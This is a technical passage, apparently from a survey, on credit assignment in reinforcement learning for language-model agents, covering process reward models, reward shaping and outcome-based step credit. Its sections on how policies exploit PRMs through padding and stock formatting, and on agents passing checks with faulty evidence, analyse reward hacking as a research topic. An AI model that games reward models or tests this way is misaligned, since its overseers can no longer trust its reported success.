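Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest that their models bypassed the written reasoning at most partly. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to reason and then name the next word, with a reward of 1 for the right word. A separate model then had to choose between candidate words using only the written reasoning. It chose better with the trained models' reasoning than with the original models' in eight of ten comparisons. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, its accuracy rose from 56.9% with one original model's reasoning to 70.1% with the trained version's. The trained models' reasoning therefore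 still contained information about the answer, but it may only have stated an answer that the model would have given anyway. Changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would test this directly.

The reasoning became narrower. Human raters compared reasoning from four models on 150 passages and chose the one that best described the plausible next words, with ties allowed. They chose the original model 48% of the time and the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward 25% of the time. Rewarding a model for predicting the one observed word does not encourage it to discuss the alternatives.

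The environment limits how many intermediate steps a coding agent can bypass. The DeepChem repair cannot pass its test unless some edit fixes the function, so the success rate must depend on the edits. But it may not depend on the paragraph of reasoning before each command, or even, if the model learned the repair in pre-training, on reading the faulty file carefully.

### Right answers with incomplete evidence

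Search agents let researchers compare an answer with the steps that should support it. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several passages, such as where a museum's founder was born. The agent can search, read a passage, check whether a passage supports a claim, or give its final answer with a list of supporting passages. The outcome reward is 1 only if the answer is right and the list matches the complete set of supporting passages.

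The table shows results for their baseline, which combined this reward with limits on unsupported claims and forbidden actions. Each figure is a percentage of all attempts on one of two question sets.

| Result | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, complete evidence | 51.8 | 31.0 |
| Right answer, evidence missing | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| Right answer, unnecessary passages listed | 4.7 | 4.6 |
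| Right answer, wrong passages listed | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Wrong answer | 29.5 | 50.4 |

About 26% of the correct answers on HotpotQA and 37% on MuSiQue came with evidence that was judged faulty. A few of these judgments may be wrong, because a question can have a valid chain of evidence that the test's makers did not list. Reviewers examined 120 such answers from each dataset and found a valid alternative chain for 18 from HotpotQA and 11 from MuSiQue, so most of the faults were real.

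Redundant steps were also common. Nearly 10% of the baseline's actions on each question set used the same tool and the same input as an earlier action. That figure includes attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

The agent also didn't always respond correctly when evidence was missing. Meng and colleagues removed an essential passage from 300 questions and tested eight training runs of the baseline on them. In 63% of cases, the agent either found another supported route to an answer or reported that the evidence was insufficient, as it should have. When they only paraphrased the evidence, it gave the right supported answer in 86% of cases.

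The baseline made these errors even though its final reward penalised them, giving zero to any attempt with missing evidence. Training on the answer alone would have rewarded all of them. Similarly, a reward for passing tests would reward a coding agent that passes them by improper means. Whether such rewards alter a model's values is a separate question.

Training on the outcome improved the steps. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave a right answer with complete evidence on 43.3% of HotpotQA questions and 22.9% of MuSiQue questions. The baseline raised each figure by about eight points. Meng and colleagues then estimated the value of individual actions by restarting from saved points, which raised the figures to 56.7% and 36.8%. Exact repeats fell to about 6% of actions. Both methods used the same final reward, so the outcome evidently contained more information about steps than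 ordinary training had extracted. Still, 22% of the improved agent's right answers on HotpotQA and 32% on MuSiQue relied on faulty evidence.

### Tasks that take people a day or more

These experiments use small models and fairly short tasks, while the strongest public models now complete much longer ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January 2026, METR (2026) had estimated it at about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released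 since 2023.

The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had worked on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

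A longer horizon requires much more reliable work. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. The chance per hour is then 50% for a model with a one-hour horizon and about 2.5% for one with a 27-hour horizon. Models must therefore be making far fewer mistakes or correcting more of them. This is strong evidence against the claim that current training methods cannot teach long sequences of actions.

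It is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from outcome rewards. Better pre-training, imitation of successful runs, rewards for individual steps and better software around the model could all contribute, and the leading laboratories do not disclose how much each contributes. Even outside evaluators can publish only part of what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That assessment was about the pace of research, not the design of rewards.

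Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

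This suggests that automatic checks matter a great deal, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of outcome rewards from that of other uses of checks, such as selecting successful runs for imitation or estimating the value of intermediate steps. Like an outcome reward, the time horizon doesn't measure the quality of those steps, since a checkable task counts as complete when the final result is right. A model could therefore reach a 27-hour horizon and still repeat searches or skip evidence.

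## Process reward models and whether they improve training

When a coding agent is rewarded only for passing its final check, a repeated search gets the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug. A process reward model (PRM) could distinguish them by scoring each step. PRMs have worked well for picking the best of several finished answers. Results from using them to train a policy are mixed, and depend on what the scores measure and how the trainer turns them into an update.

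### What a step score can mean

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs that predict whether a step is correct from PRMs that predict its value, meaning the chance that the attempt will succeed from there. Some PRMs instead predict progress, also called the advantage, which is how much the step changes that chance.

The three scores can disagree about the same step. Suppose the DeepChem agent has a 30% chance of passing just before turn 12.

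| Turn | Correct? | Value afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: opens the file with the faulty function | Yes | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| 13: notes, truthfully, that the file imports NumPy | Yes | 0.45 | 0 |
| 14: breaks a line that is easy to restore | No | 0.40 | −0.05 |

A PRM that uses values as rewards gives 0.40 for breaking the line, almost as much as for opening the right file. A PRM that rewards correctness also rewards the remark about NumPy, so an agent can increase its total reward simply by making more true remarks.

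The most direct way to label steps is to have people do it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels from people who marked the steps of 75,000 model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They trained their PRM only on the steps up to the first mistake.

Trainers can also label steps automatically by sampling continuations after each one, as described earlier. With 16 continuations from each of 60 turns, labelling one trajectory takes 960 extra runs. Each estimate then has a standard error of up to 0.125, so a true gain of 0.15 at one turn would often be too small to detect. A wrong step can also get a good label if the policy usually recovers from it. OmegaPRM uses a binary search to find the first error, so it tests about six steps of a 60-step solution instead of all 60.

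The third source of labels is another model. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) used a large model to label over 7,000 examples for DataPRM, a PRM for data-analysis agents. The labels agreed with human experts in 86% of 100 spot checks. At that rate, a 60-turn run would contain about eight wrong labels.

### From scores to an update

Because GRPO needs one number per run, many trainers combine the step scores. How they combine them affects what the policy learns. Suppose a four-step solution gets scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the policy then adds two true but pointless steps that score 0.9 each. Summing the scores rewards the extra steps by raising the total from 2.9 to 4.7, while taking the minimum leaves the result at 0.2.

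| Combined score | Original four steps | With two steps of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.90 | 4.70 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Summing or averaging the step scores rewards padding. Taking their minimum or product avoids this but favours very short solutions, which have fewer steps that could score low. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites studies in which policies trained against reward models learned to pad their solutions or to make them very short, without producing more correct answers.

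A combined score also doesn't show which steps were good. Every token in the run gets the same credit, so the PRM affects only which runs the update favours. To keep the step-level information, a trainer can credit each token with the scores of its own step and later ones, as in the version of GRPO for process rewards described earlier. It can also sample several actions from one state and compare their scores.

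### Potential-based shaping

Adding step rewards can change which policy is best. If each sound step earns 0.9 and a passing repair earns 1, an agent does far better by adding 20 sound but pointless steps than by fixing the bug. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of step reward that avoids this. Each state gets a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the agent earns the change in potential at each step:

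$$F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential could be a PRM's estimate of the chance of passing. Opening the right file at turn 12 would then earn 0.15. If the agent makes a good edit and undoes it, the second step costs exactly what the first one earned. Over a whole run, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = -\Phi(s_1)$$

The last equality holds because the potential is zero once the run is over. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they all get the same extra total, and the best policy stays the best. This is true for any potential, even a badly wrong one, whereas the earlier theorem about rewarding advantages requires accurate estimates. If an agent submits a broken repair that the PRM rates at 0.9, its last step reward is −0.9 because the potential drops to zero. Without that deduction, the agent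 would gain reward by reaching a state that the PRM rates highly and stopping there.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. When the trainer credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, the shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$. The total credit is therefore

$$R(\tau) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Under the theorem's conditions, the PRM acts as a baseline, much like PPO's critic, so it can reduce noise but doesn't change the average update. If every run fails, the average update is zero. To guide the policy when no run succeeds, a PRM must violate those conditions.

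Most PRMs do not meet the conditions for preserving the best policy, because they use the score itself as the reward instead of the change in a potential. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) state that they do not claim their rewards preserve the best policy in general. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, their reward is 1 for a move along a shortest solution and 0 for any other legal move. An agent that maximised the sum of these rewards could step away from the solution and back indefinitely, receiving 1 each time it returned. Their training method avoids this by crediting each action only with its own immediate reward.

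### Choosing among finished answers

The early evidence for PRMs came mostly from selection, in which a model writes many answers and a judge picks one. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final results with feedback on individual steps, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. According to Liu and colleagues, the selected answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with a judge trained on final results and 14.1% of the time with a PRM. The PRM improved the reasoning more, reducing the rate of step errors from 4.4% to 3.5%.

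Lightman and colleagues found a larger gap on the harder problems in MATH. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final results. The two reward models had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with the large PRM providing the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels gave better results there too. They left using reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions for later work.

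Selecting among candidate answers demands less of a PRM than training does. The candidates come from a fixed model, so a flaw in the PRM matters only if a wrong answer happens to score too high because of it, though this becomes more likely with more candidates. Qiu and colleagues used several PRMs to choose among data-analysis attempts by a 235-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy on DABStep, a set of multi-step analysis tasks.

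| Method of choosing | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| DataPRM (4 billion parameters) | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

The two mathematics PRMs did worse than a simple vote, and the smaller one got worse each time it had more candidates to choose from. Qiu and colleagues found that general PRMs miss code that runs without an error message but computes the wrong thing. These PRMs also penalize useful exploration, such as guessing a column's name, getting an error and learning the right name from it. DataPRM can run its own code to check a result, and it gives half credit for a mistake that the agent can correct.

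DeepSeek also distinguished between using PRMs for selection and using them for training. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had difficulty defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human ones did not scale. It also cited reward hacking and the burden of retraining, the objections mentioned earlier. It granted that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. It gave no figures, so this conclusion rests on a large laboratory's experience rather than a published comparison.

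### Training results in favour of step rewards

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares five rewards for training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. The table gives the model's accuracy on 1,319 test problems after training with each reward.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
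| Process only | 63.7% |

Process rewards lead by ten points, about five times the standard error from the choice of test questions. But each figure comes from a single training run, and nobody knows how much a second run would differ. The dip at 10% process reward may come from that variation. The untrained model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which exaggerates the gain from training.

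This experiment computed the process reward with a program instead of a PRM. The program compared the model's calculations with those in a worked solution and rewarded the share that matched. The last calculation in a worked solution normally produces the answer, so the "process only" reward included much of the outcome reward. GRPO then applied that single score to every token. The result therefore supports partial credit based on worked solutions, not step-by-step credit assignment. The reasoning also did not clearly improve. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the 90% process mixture.

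Qiu and colleagues tested DataPRM, a learned PRM, on agents. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with a reward that was half the final result and half the average of DataPRM's step scores. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the final result, the final result replaced that score. The trained model reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data analysis tests. Both scores were higher than those of a model trained on the outcome alone.

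After 200 updates, the outcome-only model's actions had become much less varied and its reward had stopped rising, while the other model kept more variety and continued to improve. Here too, every token in a run got the same credit. One plausible reason for the gain is that the average step score distinguishes between runs with the same outcome reward. Four failed runs all get an outcome reward of zero, but their step scores differ, so GRPO can still learn from them.

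The largest gains come from tasks where a program can work out the best move. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three puzzles, using an exact solver to score each action. In Minesweeper, for example, the solver calculates the probability of a mine under each square, using only the visible board. A move that the solver ranks best or joint best scores 1, an illegal move scores −1, and most other moves score 0. At each state the model proposes four moves, the update compares them, and the game continues with one of the highest-scoring moves. The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle.

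| | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| VinePPO | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Solver's step rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

VinePPO scores each step by sampling continuations from the current policy. Its poor results show that step-level credit alone is not enough. A policy that can't solve Sudoku gets almost no information from its own continuations, whereas the solver computes the correct answer.

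The solver helped by scoring the moves and by steering the game towards good positions. In Sokoban, a version without the steering and the side-by-side comparison still solved 22.6% of puzzles, so the rewards account for most of the gain over GRPO. The experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was the right use of the solver. Since the solver can find the best move, a trainer could instead have the model imitate it directly, but Yuan and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

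Another experiment used $\tau^2$-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests and no exact solver is available. A stronger language model suggested actions in each situation that the student model, Qwen3-8B, reached, and the student earned rewards for matching them. The student solved 46% of unseen airline tasks and 55% of unseen retail tasks, compared with 35% and 43% after training on outcome rewards. These test sets were small, with only 23 airline tasks and 53 retail tasks. In telecoms, which was not part of the training, the student solved 22.5% of tasks, barely more than the 20.2% before any training. The share of telecoms tasks it solved in all three trials fell from 7.0% to 4.4%. Much of the benefit may therefore have been knowledge specific to the airline and retail tasks, learned from the stronger model.

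### Letting the final check decide when the PRM counts

A learned PRM is most useful when the final check gives no training signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) builds this into its training rule. The model attempts each mathematics problem eight times. If some attempts pass and others fail, the update is ordinary GRPO, without the PRM. If all eight fail, each token gets credit based on the PRM's scores for its own step and all later ones, compared with the other attempts. Such failures were common before training, when the 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 46% of the problems in MATH.

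The table compares the main versions. Each average gives equal weight to six mathematics tests.

| Training signal | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final check only (GRPO) | 71.1% | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Final check only (Dr. GRPO) | 71.8% | 26.6% | not tested |
| PRM only, one score per run | 31.2% | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| PRM only, step by step | 67.7% | 21.7% | not tested |
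| One PRM score per run, only if all attempts fail | 71.0% | 26.7% | not tested |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The paper reports improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains, which give great weight to tests with low scores. In percentage points, VeriGate's average lead over GRPO is 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. About 70% of the smaller model's gain comes from one test, a set of AMC competition problems. Dr. GRPO, which only removes two divisions from the GRPO formula and uses no PRM, achieves more than half of the gain and beats VeriGate on MATH-500, 44.4% to 41.6%.

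Most of the improvement came from the gate, which raised the average from 10.0% to 26.7% when added to the crude PRM reward. Replacing the crude reward with step-level credit then added only 1.1 points. Agrawal and colleagues also tried using both signals on every problem, with five different weights on the final check. Increasing that weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made results worse.

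The PRM did help on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 MATH problems on which the smaller model still failed every attempt after a first round of training, and trained on those alone. The final-answer check gave GRPO almost nothing to learn from on these problems, and the model scored 20.0% on MATH-500. It scored 36.4% when trained with PRM rewards only and 35.0% with VeriGate. On the full training set, where the final-answer check was more informative, replacing it with the PRM hurt training, and the model scored 14.2%.

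### How a policy exploits a PRM

The collapse from 71% to 31% on GSM8K shows how training with a PRM can fail. A PRM gives some wrong solutions high scores because they look like good ones, and training gradually moves the policy towards these solutions. The policy doesn't need to represent the PRM or intend to fool it for this to happen.

Agrawal and colleagues traced this on the hard problems, using a second PRM that took no part in training.

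| Measure | Trained on PRM score only | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the PRM used in training | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Score from the second PRM | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Share of correct answers | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The PRM used in training scored the first model two and a half times as high as the second, but the independent PRM scored the first less than a quarter as high as the second. The two models got the same share of answers right. The first model had evidently learned to score well on the training PRM in particular.

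The model's wrong solutions that the PRM rated highly had more words and steps than its other wrong solutions, and repeated certain stock words. In one solution, to a problem about nested circles and squares, the model set out numbered steps with headings and restated the problem at length, but got the final ratio wrong. The reward was the product of the step scores, which should discourage extra steps, but it does little to discourage them when the PRM gives a near-maximum score to each step that follows the approved format.

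Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's update doesn't change if a stylistic trick raises the credit of every step in a group by the same amount or multiplies it by the same factor. But a step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a trick that adds 0.1 to every step's score adds 1.0 to the credit of a step with nine steps after it and only 0.1 to that of the last step. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a reward for length.

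PAPO, a study of mathematics training summarised by Liu and colleagues, found similar problems. Using PRM scores as the only reward led to reward hacking and then to the collapse of training. Multiplying the PRM score by the outcome reward was safer, but improved on outcome training only marginally and inconsistently. PAPO's own method uses the PRM only to compare correct answers with each other. VeriGate's gate does the reverse, but both methods prevent the PRM from overruling the final check.

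Another remedy is to reward each step by the change in PRM score from the previous step. The rewards over a run then sum to the last score minus the first, so padding the run with extra steps no longer accumulates reward. Potential-based shaping uses the same cancellation. The obvious remaining way to exploit the PRM is to inflate its score for the last step.

### A PRM trained from final answers alone

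If poor labels are the problem, a better PRM might solve it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPS, a way to train a PRM without step labels. A model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the answer is right. It is rewarded only for the final verdict. GRPO gives the same score to everything the model wrote, so careful checking of steps becomes more likely if it leads to better verdicts.

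They support this with a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning $Z$ reveals about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

$D$ is whether the answer is right, $R$ is the model's internal representation of the solution before it reasons, and $P_e$ is the model's error rate. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of judging the answer correctly without reasoning (1 bit of uncertainty) and is wrong 10% of the time after reasoning (0.47 bits), and that knowing the true step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. The bound doesn't determine whether the model reports that information in its labels.

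In practice, the labels improved a great deal. In ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the F1 score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 of a 72-billion-parameter PRM. The method works less well when success depends only loosely on the correctness of each step. On agents' trajectories, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The method can also fail, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which became much better at judging answers while its step judgements first improved and then deteriorated, probably because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict.

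A high ProcessBench score is evidence that a judge can find errors in solutions that other models have already written. It is weak evidence even of how well the judge can pick the best of several answers. When Fan and colleagues used their judge to choose among eight answers, accuracy averaged 72.8% before the judge was trained and 73.3% after. A perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. Another PRM, trained on sampled continuations, had a slightly better ProcessBench score than the untrained judge (61.7) but chose worse answers (69.2%).

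Neither test involves training a policy on the judge's scores. For that, the judge would also have to rank steps by how much they help, which ProcessBench doesn't test because it counts a valid but useless step as valid. The judge's remaining errors would also matter more, since the policy would produce more and more of the solutions that the judge misjudges as it trained.

### When step rewards help

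The clearest successes are on tasks where a program can judge each step, such as puzzles with solvers and arithmetic with worked solutions. For coding agents, a program can detect an invalid command or an exact repeat of an earlier search, but no solver can determine which file the agent should open next. A learned PRM has to judge that, and DataPRM's results suggest that the PRM needs training on the same kind of task and a way to run code.

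Label quality matters even when a solver provides the labels. Yuan and colleagues swapped the rewards for best and merely legal moves in a random 20% of cases, and the success rate in Sokoban fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, close to the 12.2% achieved with outcome rewards. Swapping 40% gave a higher rate, 16.8%, so the figures are too noisy to show a precise relationship between label errors and success. The error bars cover repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training runs. Random errors are also less harmful than a PRM's errors, which follow patterns that a policy can learn.

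It is unclear whether PRMs mainly help small models. VeriGate's lead halved between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and PRM-only training severely damaged the smaller model but hardly hurt the larger one. However, Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights of the smaller model and only a small set of added weights in the larger one, which may have limited both the benefit and the damage in the larger model. All the policies in these training comparisons had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the comparisons are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

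The other gap is that most of these comparisons do not equalize compute. The GSM8K study's rule takes almost no compute to apply, so its comparison is fair in this respect. DataPRM uses about 21,000 tokens to check one attempt. Yuan and colleagues gave GRPO and their own method the same number of responses at the first move of each update, but did not match the total. In VeriGate, a 7-billion-parameter PRM scores a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the outcome-only baseline gets no extra compute to compensate.

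That computation could be used for more attempts at each problem. On a problem with a 5% pass rate, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and eight more attempts would produce one in about a third of those groups. The closest comparison in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces uninformative groups with new ones. It averaged 24.6%, no better than GRPO. But DAPO moves on to other problems instead of retrying the hard ones, so this result doesn't show whether the computation is better used on a PRM or on more attempts at the same problem.

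## Estimating step credit from the final outcome

A trainer can also use the final check as the only source of reward, without a PRM, and try to divide its result more accurately among the steps. Many methods of this kind estimate the agent's chance of success before and after an action and credit the action with the difference.

Suppose ten runs of a task reach the same situation. Five of them make a certain tool call, and three of those five pass. The other five do something else and all fail. The estimated chance of success is 0.3 before the call (three runs in ten) and 0.6 after it (three in five), so the call gets a credit of +0.3 in all five runs, including the two that fail. In those two, the negative credit goes to the later steps that lowered the chance from 0.6 to zero.

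GRPO would give the call +1.53 in each of the three passing runs and −0.65 in each of the two failing ones. The average is +0.65, which is the credit of 0.3 divided by the group's standard deviation of 0.46. GRPO is therefore right on average here too. Estimating the chance of success at each step removes the noise from what happened afterwards, if the estimates are good.

### Restarting, or finding runs that overlap

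The most direct way to estimate the chance of success from an intermediate step is to retry from that step. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) does this for math problems. At points along a solution, the model generates several new continuations, and the fraction that reach the correct answer becomes the estimated value of that point.

Zhang defines a step's credit as the run's final reward minus the value before the step. This corrects GRPO's baseline, but the tool call in a failed run would still get 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Subtracting the value before the call from the value after it gives 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, because this difference doesn't depend on how the later steps went in that run.

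VinePPO outperformed ordinary PPO on GSM8K and MATH. The method takes more resources with agents because each continuation needs its own copy of the environment, and according to Zhang, resetting an environment can take from seconds to minutes. Fresh continuations also provide little information if the policy almost never succeeds, as in the Sudoku experiment described earlier.

GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) avoids restarts by finding states that several runs happened to reach. It first scores each run as GRPO does. It then groups the actions that the runs took from the same state, compares the outcomes within that smaller group, and adds the result to the run's score.

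In the example, all ten runs share the first situation, so GiGPO's comparison there is the same as GRPO's, and the call still gets −0.65 in the two runs that made it but failed. GiGPO helps at the next turn, where it compares the five runs that made the call only with each other. Their average reward is 0.6, so before normalisation a pass counts as 0.4 better than expected instead of 0.7. If only one run visits a state, GiGPO has nothing to compare it with.

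### Looking back from a success

Another approach starts from the successful runs and asks which actions are more common in them than in general. In the example, all three successful runs made the tool call, but only half of all the runs did. The ratio of these two frequencies, 1 to 0.5, is 2. This is the hindsight ratio:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's usual probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $h$ is the probability of that action among runs that succeeded. A ratio above 1 means the action is associated with success.

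Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the language model itself to estimate $h$. After a run ends, the trainer adds the successful ending to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action in the run. The model only scores existing text, so this takes about 8.3% of the training time. HCAPO then divides each action's score by the run's average, multiplies the result by the final reward and standardises it across the group. It adds this correction to the GRPO score. In successful runs, it sets any negative correction to zero.

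Dividing by the run's average is a crude substitute for dividing by $\pi$. Suppose only one command makes sense at a given step, and the agent would choose it 99% of the time with or without being given the final outcome, so the true ratio is 1. If the average score in the run is 0.8, HCAPO's ratio is 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, and the routine step gets extra credit for being predictable. HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the final reward. In a failed run with a reward of zero, the product is zero for every action, so HCAPO does not separate a useful tool call from the mistake that followed it.

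Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that in some tasks nobody needs to estimate $h$ at all. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the chance of success from state $s$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. In the example this is 0.6/0.3 = 2, the same ratio as before. The last step relies on two assumptions. An action must always lead to the same next state, and the chance of success must depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there or how many steps it has left.

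To estimate $\Phi$, GraphHCA merges the runs for a task into one graph in which identical states become a single point. It sets $\Phi$ to 1 at successful endings and 0 at failures, and works backwards using

$$\hat\Phi(s) = 0.95 \times \text{the average of } \hat\Phi(s') \text{ over the actions taken from } s$$

The factor of 0.95 makes shorter routes to success worth slightly more. An action's credit is the change in the logarithm of $\hat\Phi$. GraphHCA raises values of $\hat\Phi$ below 0.01 to 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. It then standardises the credits across all actions taken from the same state and adds them to the GRPO scores.

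In the example, each of the five tool calls gets a step score of +1 and each of the five alternatives gets −1. A tool call in a failed run therefore gets −0.65 + 1 = +0.35, so training still makes it more likely.

The standardisation discards the size of the difference between success rates. If the two actions had estimated success rates of 0.51 and 0.50, they would still get +1 and −1. Such a small difference will often be noise, since an estimate of 0.6 from five runs has a standard error of about 0.22.

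The assumptions fit a simulated household better than a software repository. Reading the faulty function changes what a coding agent knows but leaves the files unchanged. If the state consists only of the files, GraphHCA would assign the same state to an agent that has read the function and one that hasn't. If the state also includes everything the agent has read, hardly any two runs would share a state.

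### Tracing the final check

Li and colleagues get their evidence from the checker. In their earlier flight-booking example, the checker has separate conditions for the booking, the route and the price. VICT uses these conditions to decide which actions should get a different score.

An engineer writes an adapter that exposes the conditions and confirms that together they reproduce the original verdict. During training, a program links an action to a condition if the log shows that the action changed the relevant fact, revealed it, made it final or broke a rule. The program then looks for a small set of conditions that decided the result, meaning those whose loss would lower a passing run's score or whose repair would raise a failing run's score. The method makes a limited adjustment to the GRPO scores of actions linked to this set and leaves the scores of all other actions unchanged.

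Suppose the agent books the right route but exceeds the budget. Changing only the budget condition from failed to met would turn the failure into a pass, so the adjustment applies only to actions linked to the budget, such as choosing the fare. The program changes the condition in its list without running the task again, so Li and colleagues say a link makes an action eligible for credit but doesn't prove that the action caused the result.

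A control experiment suggests that VICT's performance depends on which actions are linked to which conditions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VICT succeeded on 93.7% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 83.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. When Li and colleagues randomised the links, the rates fell to 79.4% and 67.3%, close to the 77.6% and 66.1% they report for GRPO. Rewarding the agent directly for each satisfied condition gave 88.6% and 78.2%, so the conditions alone account for much of the gain over GRPO.

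VICT doesn't require anyone to judge individual steps, but it does require an adapter that splits the checker into its parts. The adapters took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours to write. VICT also made training about 12% to 17% slower on ALFWorld and WebShop. The method depends on the checker having several parts, and the test for the DeepChem bug checks only a single number, so VICT has little to trace there.

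### The model's own citations

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's notes instead. Its agents run document searches so long that the history outgrows the context the model can handle. The model then replaces the history with a summary that cites the numbers of the turns that supplied important evidence. At the end of the run, it also cites turns, and each citation is a guess about which steps mattered.

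A model could earn extra credit by citing everything, so the trainer compares citations across runs of the same question. It treats two searches as the same action if they retrieve largely the same documents. The GRPO score of each cited turn is then multiplied by a weight:

| Who cites a matching turn | Weight in a successful run | Weight in a failed run |
|---|---|---|
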